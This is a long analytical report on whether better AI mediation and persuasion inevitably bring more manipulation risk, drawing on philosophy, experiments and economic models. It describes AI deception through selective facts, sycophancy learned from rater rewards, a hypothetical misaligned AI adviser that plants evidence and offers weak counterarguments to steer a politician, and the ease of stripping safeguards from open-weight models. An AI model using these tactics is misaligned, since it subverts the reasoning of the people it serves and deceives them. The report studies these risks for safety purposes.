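# Capability and manipulation risk in AI mediation and persuasion: whether the tradeoff can be avoided

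## AI mediation, AI persuasion and the meaning of manipulation

Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) systems can change what people believe and what they agree to. In AI persuasion, a system argues for a belief or an action. In AI mediation, a system helps people who are in dispute, or who are deliberating about a public question, find terms they can all accept. There is demand for both. Consumers seek out coaching programs that persuade them to exercise, and many small disputes never reach a human mediator. But these uses may draw on the same skills as manipulation, so that a system that gets better at arguing fairly or brokering agreements also gets better at manipulating people. This report calls that claimed link the tradeoff. Whether developers can avoid it is partly an empirical question and partly a question of what counts as manipulation, which philosophers still dispute.

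*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot argues a policy position. In outline, a participant marks a belief about a public-policy question on a scale from 0 to 100, then discusses it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, unaware that the researchers have told the model which side to argue for. Afterwards the participant marks the scale again and decides whether to back the final view, first with a commitment in principle and then with money. One version of the instructions names manipulative tactics for the model to use, while another gives it only the hidden goal and forbids it to invent facts or deceive.

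*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) describes mediation as a voluntary and private process in which a neutral mediator helps the parties reach their own settlement. The mediator cannot impose one. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes an AI mediator called Adri, which starts with a separate private chat with each party. It asks what happened, which dates and documents matter and what a resolution would look like, then searches the answers for common ground. When talks stall, human mediators sometimes make a mediator's proposal. They work out terms in private, put them to each side separately, and hear each side's yes or no in confidence, as Bloomberg Government's *A Mediator's Private Whisper Can Break a Million-Dollar Deadlock* (2025) explains. An AI mediator that both held private chats and made such proposals would know what each party wanted and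 would accept, and neither party would see what it had told the other. Parts of this are already being tested. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), the AI mediator sees both disputants' priorities and decides after every message whether to step in.

### How a language model comes to persuade people

Both kinds of system run on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting what text should come next, one piece at a time. Developers first pre-train the model on hundreds of billions of words or more, from which it learns facts, styles and ways of arguing, including dishonest ones. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves in conversation. People, or a reward model that imitates their judgments, score the model's candidate replies, and developers adjust the model towards replies that score well. Finally, whoever deploys the model adds written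 instructions, such as which position to defend.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) traces persuasive and deceptive behaviour to examples in the pre-training data, rewards in later training, and instructions. A model can therefore manipulate without being asked to, because it may have learned from manipulative characters in novels or been rewarded for replies that won approval for bad reasons.

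Capability means what a model can do. Alignment means the degree to which its aims and conduct match what its developers and users properly want. A model that faithfully helps a fraudster is obedient but not aligned, because fraud is not a proper aim. For manipulation, it helps to also distinguish latent capacity, propensity and efficacy. A model's latent capacity is what it could do if someone trained or instructed it to manipulate. Its propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics under given instructions. Its efficacy is how much a conversation with it changes people's beliefs or actions, by whatever means. A model with a high propensity might have low efficacy, for example if it flatters users constantly without changing their beliefs or actions.

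### Persuasion and its neighbours

From here on, persuasion means influencing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Some philosophers use the word only for the fair kind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both, as do Jones and Bergen, who point out that people and AI systems instructed to change someone's mind are likely to mix the two. The fair kind, rational persuasion, offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence that the listener can test. It can appeal to emotions, since they often carry information that a good decision should take into account.

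Manipulation is unfair persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI system's output manipulative when it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. None of these conditions refers to the system's intent.

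Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. It can be done using only true statements, which is known as paltering. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by talking about real recent crashes. Manipulation can also work without deception, for example by playing on someone's guilt without giving them a false belief. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a machine, so Jones and Bergen look at behaviour instead. In their account, a model deceives strategically if it can give true output but selectively gives misleading output where rewards or instructions favour it. A model that gets facts wrong at random is not deceiving strategically, although the reader may end up just as misinformed.

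Coercion changes a person's options rather than their reasoning. Carroll and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, describe it as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one, which the person then rationally takes. Coercion is harder to distinguish from manipulation when the pressure is mild. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) includes an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will cause upset, and the patient, who could refuse and is not convinced, takes it anyway. Faden, Beauchamp and King class this as manipulation.

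A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any. For example, a cafeteria might put healthier food at eye level, or a surgeon might cite a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative because every choice has to be framed somehow. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a packed subway train who cannot avoid bumping into people, but deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse him. The same reasoning applies to an AI mediator that offers two draft settlements. It must list one first, but that does not excuse whatever order its designers choose. Philosophers still disagree about which nudges are manipulative.

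### What makes influence manipulative

The oldest idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. Taken literally, this test covers almost nothing, since guilt trips, flattery and exaggeration all involve the target's thinking. Broadening it to any influence that is not strictly rational would wrongly include graphic warnings about texting while driving, an appeal to imagine oneself in another's place, and a good suit at a job interview. One could instead widen "reason" to include appropriate emotional appeals, but that requires already knowing which appeals are appropriate, which the test was supposed to determine.

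In a second group of accounts, manipulation depends on concealment. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Much writing on AI follows them. For instance, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. This approach is appealing because people cannot consent to or resist influence they do not notice.

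Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, counters this with cases of manipulation in full view. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is too dangerous tells his daughter again and again that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride is no longer manipulating once the buyer sees through him, although he has done exactly the same thing. The account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is, and it encourages governments to lecture the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. Requiring only that the manipulator *try* to hide the influence would solve the salesman case but not the father's, because the father isn't trying to hide anything.

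Robert Noggle's account of manipulation starts from its effect on the target's mind. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) considers this account the most significant of recent efforts to clarify the concept. In Noggle's 1996 version, mental states have ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. This explains why guilt trips are manipulative, provided the guilt is excessive, and how a person can manipulate with facts alone, by drawing attention to ones that don't matter for the choice.

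Philosophers disagree about whose ideals determine whether influence is manipulative. Noggle's 1996 account relies on what the influencer regards as faulty, while others, such as Jason Hanna, apply an objective standard. A zealot who terrifies people about an imaginary danger that he sincerely fears manipulates them by Hanna's standard but not by Noggle's. Nagging is also hard to explain, because a parent nagged into buying a phone may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" treats giving in as the mistake of acting against one's own better judgment. Noggle's encyclopedia entry leaves open whether this will convince anyone.

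On Klenk's own account, a person manipulates when they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregard whether that method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for it. The salesman may honestly think the car suits the buyer, but he still manipulates if he chose his pitch for its persuasive effect and would have used it even if it showed the buyer no reason to buy. Klenk first called such influence "careless" but prefers "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, since many manipulators plan with great care. The account is very broad, so parents of small children manipulate constantly by this standard, as do designers of well-meant nudges, and coercion may be one kind of manipulation. Klenk accepts all this because, in his view, calling an action manipulative does not by itself condemn it.

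Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that it is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses, lacking transparency and departing from what people expect in the situation, and that no sharp line separates it from other kinds of influence.

### Four features of manipulation by AI

Carroll and colleagues restate these debates in terms researchers could try to apply to a machine. They identify four features that notions of AI manipulation depend on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

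A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would raise its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with a causal influence diagram, a chart of what affects what. If a path runs from the system's action, through the person's behaviour, to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to control that behaviour. A recommender rewarded for clicks over many weeks has such a path through the user's tastes, because a user with more predictable tastes clicks more reliably. An incentive alone proves little, since a system may never learn to act on it.

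In this account, a system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts its behaviour to keep or increase its influence on the person. If it does, planning is a better explanation than accident. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure because asking people whether they noticed an influence prompts them to say yes. Harm means that the person would have been better off without the influence. Judging this requires knowing how the person would have changed anyway and deciding which changes are bad, which is a political question as often as a technical one.

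Carroll and colleagues do not combine the four into a definition, because a definition without intent would count a single accident in training as manipulation, and one without harm would count a program that orders maths exercises to improve pupils' understanding, since its whole purpose is to change what pupils believe. They do think covertness is probably necessary, arguing that a person who knows of the influence is open to persuasion if they assent to it and is coerced if they do not. The father's guilt trip fits neither description well. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) apply incentive, intent and covertness to the wording of European law. They compromise by treating covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that fails for guilt trips.

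### Four hard cases

Suppose a smoker asks a chatbot about quitting and receives true, frightening statistics on lung disease. The loose version of the bypassing account would object to the fear, but few others should, because the influence is open, the figures bear directly on the decision, and fear is a fitting response to a large danger. On Noggle's account, the chatbot would manipulate the smoker if it picked a rare and horrible complication and kept returning to it until the smoker's fear was out of proportion to the risk, even if every figure was correct. El-Sayed and colleagues call this fearmongering, which includes exaggerating minor dangers by repetition. On Klenk's account, whether the chatbot manipulates depends on why it selects the figures. It manipulates if it selects them because fear is effective, but not if it selects them because they show the smoker why quitting makes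 sense, even though the two conversations could match word for word.

Suppose a landlord and a former tenant are in mediation over a deposit. The tenant tells the mediator that the landlord is a lying crook, and the mediator tells the landlord that the tenant "has doubts about the cleaning bill". The landlord does not know that the mediator has changed the message, so on the covert account this looks like manipulation. Noggle's test gives a mixed result, because the landlord now underestimates how little the tenant thinks of him or her, but will probably focus better on the bill, which is what the dispute is about. Klenk would ask whether the mediator softened the insult to help the landlord understand the complaint behind it, or only to get a signature. Cohen would call it manipulation but see little wrong with it, since he thinks much manipulation smooths over this kind of friction.

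Whether the mediator manipulated the landlord by removing the insult seems to depend on two facts. The first is whether the parties expect a mediator to filter what they say. If both agreed to that at the start, the landlord has little to complain about. The second is whether the insult told the landlord something useful. It probably didn't here, because the parties are unlikely to meet again. But between business partners who must work together for ten years, open contempt is evidence about whether the deal will last, and a mediator who removes it withholds information they need to decide whether to accept the deal.

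In the third case, the same mediator tells the tenant how slow and expensive a court claim would be, but does not mention that the landlord has lost the receipts. Everything the tenant hears is true. The mediator does not literally bypass the tenant's reasoning, since the tenant thinks carefully and well, though about only part of the evidence. On the other three accounts, this is manipulation. The tenant cannot see that the mediator has selected the facts, and ends up with a false idea of how strong the claim is because the mediator aimed for a settlement without regard to what the tenant had reason to do.

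Jones and Bergen give selective use of facts as their example of a case where no clear line separates rational from manipulative persuasion, and for an open advocate that seems right. People expect a salesman to leave things out and can discount what he says, but they have no such defence against someone who claims to be neutral. Confidentiality complicates this. If the landlord mentioned the receipts in a private session, the mediator may have promised not to disclose them. That promise can justify silence about the receipts, but not a one-sided speech about the costs of court.

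In the last case, human raters compare pairs of replies during post-training and slightly prefer the ones that praise the user's ideas. The finished model tells users that their business plans are excellent, and they trust its advice more as a result. Carroll and colleagues describe how this can happen when a system trained for human approval has an incentive to get it by any available means. Yet nobody wanted the model to flatter users, and the model itself may have no plan to win them over. If manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, as some accounts hold, such a model has not manipulated anyone.

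Philosophers can respond in several ways to the requirement that manipulation be intentional. They can reject it, or say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. They can follow Klenk and ask whether the influence shows any concern for the user's reasons, which raters' approval does not show. Or they can blame designers for taking too little care. Marcia Baron already relaxes the requirement for people, arguing that it is enough to want a result and be reckless about how one gets it, even without being aware of the intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests that lawyers impute intention to an AI system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects. These proposals are mostly about whom to blame, and the flattered user judges the business plan less well whichever one is adopted.

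### A working definition

The accounts disagree about whether manipulation lies in the influencer's attitude, the target's awareness or the damage to the target's thinking. The last is the most useful for comparing AI systems, so this report's working definition of manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about the choice. Akbulut and colleagues use a similar definition, but theirs specifies "deliberately" getting round a person's reasoning. Here, covertness and intent count as evidence of manipulation, because an influence that someone has hidden, or that adapts to keep its hold, is more likely to be manipulative.

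The third case exposes a weakness in this definition, because someone who believes a lie may reason flawlessly from it. "Ability to reason about the choice" must therefore include an undistorted view of the relevant facts, or the definition would miss most deception. There is also no agreed measure of how much weakening is too much, and Cohen is probably right that it is a matter of degree. With those provisos, the definition gives usable answers. The smoker's statistics are fair so long as the fear they cause is in proportion to the danger. Softening the insult is fair unless it hides something the landlord needed to know. The one-sided account of going to court is manipulation, and the flattery is too when the praise, rather than the quality of the advice, wins the user over.

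### Process harm, outcome harm and the mechanisms behind them

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy or to the integrity of their thinking, and they hold that manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. If the mediator manipulates the tenant into a settlement that happens to be better than anything a court would have given, the tenant suffers process harm but not outcome harm. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm, as when a sound argument persuades someone to cook a child a nutritious meal containing an ingredient to which the child, unknown to anyone, is allergic.

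Not everyone accepts that manipulation always does some harm. Cohen denies that it is even typically bad, and Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it violates some other right. Legal bans often depend on outcomes too. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But there are practical reasons to assess the process as well. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories, for example, can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can also examine a model's tactics before they release it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is the rougher proxy, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

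El-Sayed and colleagues sort the means of AI persuasion into six mechanisms and rank them by how likely each is to cause process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | False authority, posing as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting (making people doubt their own grip on reality), fearmongering, social pressure, threats | Higher |
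| Anthropomorphism | Human names, simulated feelings, speaking as "I" | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, mirroring, flattery, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, anchoring on a first figure, framing, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views or personality | Lower |

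The list comes from a literature review and workshops, and El-Sayed and colleagues say that it is incomplete and that the ranking is not an exact science. Some placements are debatable. They class threats as manipulative, though many philosophers would call them coercion. They give cherry-picking only an intermediate rank, which seems too low for a mediator, because a party often cannot check the mediator's account of the other side.

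The lower rows matter most for the tradeoff. Personalisation does little damage in itself. Someone who wants to cut their carbon emissions deserves to hear the environmental case for the train, and someone in a hurry deserves to hear that it is faster. But a manipulator can use the same kind of knowledge to identify someone who is anxious and will respond to fear. Rapport makes people more receptive to both good and bad arguments. A developer could forbid an AI mediator from gaslighting or threatening anyone without losing anything of value, but a mediator that could not win the parties' trust or learn what each of them cared about would be of little use.

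## The argument that manipulation risk must grow with capability

Mediators and manipulators both have to win people's trust and find out what they care about. People who think the tradeoff is unavoidable start from this overlap, which worried researchers before chatbots were in wide use. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed a field of research on AI that helps people and machines work together, and warned that this research might also produce systems that are better at deceiving and threatening. Beth Barnes wrote *Risks from AI persuasion* when GPT-3 was among the best language models, and thought companies might build persuasive systems unintentionally, by rewarding whatever their customers liked.

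Put together with later work, these worries make an argument with four premises:

1. Helpful and manipulative influence draw on the same abilities.
2. The people a system addresses cannot reliably tell the two apart.
3. While alignment lags behind capability, training rewards influence whatever its means.
4. Safeguards that remove manipulation also remove the benefit, or someone can remove the safeguards.

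If all four premises are true, every improvement in AI mediation or persuasion increases the risk of manipulation, and developers can do little about it. But some of the premises are weaker than others, and "manipulation risk" can mean several things. Under one of those meanings, the argument needs only the first premise.

### The same abilities

Dafoe and colleagues divide the abilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institution-building, and they give a harmful use for each. They call the harmful side coercion, meaning threats or force, but count deception among the abilities it uses. Understanding others helps an agent find deals they will like, but it also helps the agent exploit their weaknesses. An agent that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat. Someone who knows how to design institutions for cooperation can use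 that knowledge to get obedience, or to make existing institutions serve narrow ends. Their point about communication is the most relevant to mediation. When people's interests partly conflict, an agent that wants to cooperate has to learn to send messages that others take to be honest and to spot dishonest ones, and a good liar needs both skills.

In the deposit dispute, suppose the AI mediator learns that the tenant needs the money by Friday and that the landlord fears a bad review more than a cleaning bill. It can propose that the landlord return most of the deposit tomorrow and the tenant post nothing online, which suits them both. Or it can tell the tenant on Thursday evening that talks like these often drag on for weeks, and then propose a low figure. The second approach requires no additional skill or knowledge, only a different aim.

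Classifications of mental abilities group cooperative and manipulative skills together. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists cooperation, negotiation and deception as social skills. *AI Deception* (2025) describes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, as supporting prediction, coordination and manipulation. *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, makes the broadest claim, that essentially every ability that gives a system influence over others is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or bad ends. This includes the ability to punish, since social norms don't work if nobody can punish the people who break them.

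But an ability can be useful for both purposes and still be much more useful for one of them. Knowing the law on deposits helps a mediator who wants to explain it more than one who is willing to make it up, although it does help with paltering. Dafoe and colleagues suggest some abilities that may favour cooperation, including skill at cheap talk, meaning messages that anyone can send freely and that commit nobody to anything, because a listener who gains nothing from them can stop listening. They also suggest trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify what a system observed, norms against lying, and contracts that bind several parties at once. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, argue for concentrating on skills that reliably improve welfare and avoiding "dangerously dual-use" ones.

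However, most of the candidates that Dafoe and colleagues list are arrangements that people have to set up around a model and keep honest, rather than abilities of the model. A trusted mediator favours honesty only if it deserves the trust. Premise 1 therefore looks roughly right about the model itself.

### Reasons to build cooperative AI anyway

Dafoe and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should stop. They hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall, and they give three reasons. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate. It can hurt outsiders, as when firms collude on prices, but this side effect should usually be smaller than the benefit if most people share in the gains. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched, while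 gains in cooperative skill add up. They think this holds best for coercion that only moves wealth around, but they extend it to destructive power, citing nuclear deterrence. Third, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better historically than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, as when cells joined into organisms, and tribes into cities and then states.

The chess comparison is doubtful for AI persuasion because it depends on both players training. It might hold for two companies whose AI negotiators face each other. But a customer who talks alone to a company's chatbot gets no better at resisting it when the company installs a new version. The hypothesis applies to gains that are "broadly distributed", but at present gains go first to whoever runs the model.

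A more practical reply is that other people are developing these abilities anyway. The forum post *Cooperative AI* makes this point and concludes that the field should study the abilities as they emerge and try to promote the beneficial uses ahead of the harmful ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course calls this differential technology development and compares it to introducing seat belts before fast cars. It concedes that this is hard to do, since few people could have predicted how much seat belts would matter before the first car accidents. It also advises great care with abilities to influence others while nobody is confident of solving alignment. It is still an open question whether developers can advance the good uses separately, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites funding applications from researchers to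 study it.

### Whether people can tell the difference

Sometimes people cannot detect manipulation from the message alone. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent prompts someone to stand up. It may do so because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, or mainly because an insurer requires its customers to comply with a programme. The words and timing could be identical in both cases, so the person would have to know whose interest the prompt serves to tell them apart.

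*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from 2026, makes a stronger case for premise 2. It imagines a politician whose AI adviser is nearly always right. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI suggests that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. Over a month, evidence builds up from a think tank report, constituents' emails and a remark by the chief of staff, and most of it traces back to the same AI. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI supplies the weakest ones it can find. Some of the evidence is fake, but the post suggests that an AI could often persuade without lying, by highlighting some facts and leaving out others.

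This example ties manipulation to capability more closely than one about a smooth-talking salesman would. The politician reasonably trusts the AI because of its record, and a more capable AI would have a better one. The post assumes that the AI is trying hard to mislead, and claims only that it could make people believe slightly crazy things. It does not claim that the AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, and suggests that the AI probably would not need to do so to reach its goals.

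Barnes had an evolutionary reason to doubt that manipulation is easy. People who fell for every stranger's tricks would have done badly in the ancestral environment, so few easy tricks should be left. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) calls people's defences against such tricks "epistemic vigilance" and argues that credible human communication depends on them, because people who could not assess what others told them would soon stop trusting anyone. Partly for such reasons, Barnes gave only a 15% chance that "highly competent persuasion" would be feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. Persuasion at that level would mean that about half of people trusted an AI above their other sources for the few days after talking to it, despite a warning beforehand that it might lie and fake videos. Barnes gave a 30% chance for a companion that influences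 its user as much as an opinionated partner would, and the same for an assistant that people let filter their news, but called all the numbers "very made-up".

The evolutionary argument is about short encounters with people one has no reason to trust. Barnes thought months with a companion or an assistant could be quite different. The argument is therefore least reassuring about long relationships, such as the politician's with the adviser, which are the most important cases.

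A better objection to premise 2 is that people may not need to tell good advice from bad. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) model a person whose adviser is honest with some known probability and otherwise may send any message. The person wants the best result they can guarantee, whatever a dishonest adviser would do. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best policy is to take reports at face value within a "trust region" and to treat anything more extreme as if it lay on the region's edge. This limits how far a dishonest adviser can push the person. For example, someone who starts at even odds might accept any figure from 30% to 70% and treat a report of 99% as 70%.

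The right width for the range depends on how likely the adviser is to be honest. For a question with two possible answers, if that chance is below one half, the range shrinks to nothing and the person should ignore the adviser. Above one half, advice is worth having as long as the information would be useful at all. With more possible answers, advice can be worth having even from an adviser that is probably misaligned. With this protection, however, the person discounts advice even in the 99% of cases where the adviser is honest. The protection also requires knowing how likely the adviser is to be aligned, which nobody knows precisely for a real AI system.

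### The prosecutor and the judge

Even a person who knows exactly how a persuader works can end up doing what the persuader wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially think there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He cannot lie, since the law makes him report the full result of his investigation, but he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness.

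The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, for every 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

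The prosecutor cannot do better than this. Honest evidence raises the judge's estimate in some cases and lowers it in others, but if she interprets it correctly, her estimates must average 30%. She convicts only when her estimate is at least 50%, so she can convict in at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication would win the prosecutor more convictions, even one that let him lie. Against a judge like this, greater skill at persuasion eventually stops helping, which counts against the idea that the risk must keep growing.

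Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the prosecutor as "manipulating" the judge's action, but there is a good case that this is not manipulation. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and she is no worse off on average. She would be right about 70 people if she acquitted everyone, and she is also right about 70 if she follows the investigation, because she convicts all 30 guilty people and acquits 40 of the innocent ones. She has no false beliefs and nothing has weakened her reasoning, so under the working definition the prosecutor has not manipulated her. Klenk might disagree, because the prosecutor chooses his tests for their effect on the verdict and does not care whether they show her what happened. The 30 innocent people she now convicts are also much worse off, although they were not the ones being persuaded.

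All this depends on the judge knowing the rule. Kamenica (2019) stresses in a review that the theory is about people who understand how the information is generated. A judge who wrongly believed the investigation was thorough would take every guilty result as proof, even though only half of the defendants with that result are guilty. The prosecutor could then run an investigation that always points to guilt, report the result honestly and get all 100 defendants convicted. People who use an AI mediator are closer to this mistaken judge, because they usually do not know how it chooses what to tell them.

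The theory also assumes a persuader who reports honestly. When Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, asked whether the theory could help people learn from persuasive AI, Eric Neyman replied that getting the AI to tell the truth is the much bigger challenge. For the tradeoff, the example shows only that a rule against lying does not stop a persuader from choosing evidence to suit itself, and that the harm this does depends largely on whether the audience knows the evidence was selected.

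### What training rewards

Developers can easily find out whether a conversation has changed someone's mind by asking them. Barnes calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations, and people could report their opinions after each one. Finding out whether an explanation was correct is harder, because someone has to know the right answer. A company that trains on customer satisfaction may therefore get a system that tells people what they want to hear and reinforces their misconceptions, even if nobody at the company wants that. Persuasion is much easier to reward than correct explanation, and Barnes saw the resulting difficulty of training a system to explain correctly as a special case of the alignment problem.

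The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, raises the same concern about the current practice of training models on people's ratings. It adds that training a model to give true answers can accidentally reward deception that is subtler and harder to detect.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model how such a reward would affect advice. The AI knows more than the person it advises, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the person feels. It therefore tilts its advice towards what that person would like to believe. People who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. People who anticipate the tilt can correct for its predictable part, as the judge did with the prosecutor's rule, but they still learn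 less than they could because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Their awareness of the tilt can even make the advice itself worse.

"Whatever its means" is the doubtful part of premise 3. Developers choose what to reward, and they need not reward the user's opinion at the end of a chat. Barnes recommended training models for truthfulness and calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants), not on naive customer feedback. Carroll and colleagues point out that an incentive to manipulate does not guarantee that a system learns to do it. Immediate feedback is a poor training signal even for manipulation, because what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe or what they will act on a month later. A system trained on it may become good mainly at getting people to say they agree.

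Premise 3 is also the only temporary one. It holds "while alignment lags", so it describes present practice and methods. The other premises would still hold if alignment were solved, at least for people who wanted to misuse the technology.

### The cost of safeguards

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, limiting manipulation will probably also restrict beneficial uses of AI in education, emotional support and commerce. An economic model in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) shows when a safeguard must remove as much benefit as the harm it prevents, and when it need not.

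In the model, a designer must decide who gets a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Each person it helps counts as +1, each person it harms as −1, and each untreated person as 0. The designer knows only what share of the group would benefit. An AI can use further information, such as genetic markers or medical images, to choose whom to treat. The AI may be aligned and maximise the designer's score, or misaligned and minimise it. The designer cannot check individual choices, but can fix how many people the AI treats and limit how informative its data may be.

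In Fudenberg and Liang's example, a treatment would help 4/9 of a group and harm the rest. In a group of 900, it would help 400 people and harm 500. Without the AI, the designer should treat nobody and score 0. If the designer lets the AI use unrestricted information to choose 400 people to treat, the score can range from +400, if the AI picks exactly the 400 who benefit, to −400, if it uses the same information to pick 400 of those whom the treatment harms. Letting it treat only 200 people narrows the range to between +200 and −200.

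Their first result is that this always happens when the information is unrestricted. The designer can choose how much to risk by changing how many people the AI treats, but each unit of possible gain adds one unit of possible loss. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore not use the AI at all. Gain and loss rise together because information that helps an aligned AI find the right patients is equally useful to a misaligned AI looking for the wrong ones, which makes this a pure case of premise 4.

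The main result is that limiting the *kind* of information improves the balance between possible gain and possible loss. Suppose the designer chooses data that may identify people who will clearly benefit, but cannot single out any subgroup in which fewer than a third would benefit. The designer also cuts the number treated to 150. At best, all 150 benefit, for a score of +150. At worst, only a third benefit, so 50 are helped and 100 harmed, for a score of −50. The possible gain has fallen by five eighths and the possible loss by seven eighths, so the possible gain is now three times the possible loss. If the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8, the unrestricted scheme is worth −100 and the restricted one +25. In general, where a treatment is unlikely to help, the designer should leave the AI free to learn who will clearly benefit and may need to limit what it can learn about who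 will clearly be harmed. Where the treatment is likely to help, the reverse applies.

The AI in this model assigns treatments rather than persuading people, so the model is only an analogy for persuasion. By that analogy, a designer might let an AI mediator learn which issues each party cares about most, but hide facts that are mainly useful for applying pressure. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can limit the data in any way, and they leave open which limits are possible in practice. In the deposit dispute, the tenant's Friday deadline made the good settlement possible and also gave the mediator a way to apply pressure, so hiding it would have prevented both. The AI in their model is also either wholly aligned or wholly hostile, whereas a real mediator might only put slightly too much weight on getting a signature.

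The other half of premise 4 is that people can remove safeguards. This is clearest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on them, such as content filters, as trivial to disable, and estimates that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the leading private ones. It treats building models that resist harmful retraining as a research goal. A company that runs its model on its own servers has more control, though *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that a few prompts from someone without technical skill can be enough to make a model manipulative. But a fraudster who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model does not change the mediator that a court or a housing association uses, which limits what this half of the premise can prove.

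### Three conclusions

The argument might support any of three conclusions, which need different premises.

| Conclusion | Premises needed | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Latent capacity rises | 1 | Gains in mediation or fair persuasion that are useless to a manipulator |
| The manipulation that someone can get from a deployed system rises | 1, 2 and 4 | Safeguards that hold, or targets who can protect themselves |
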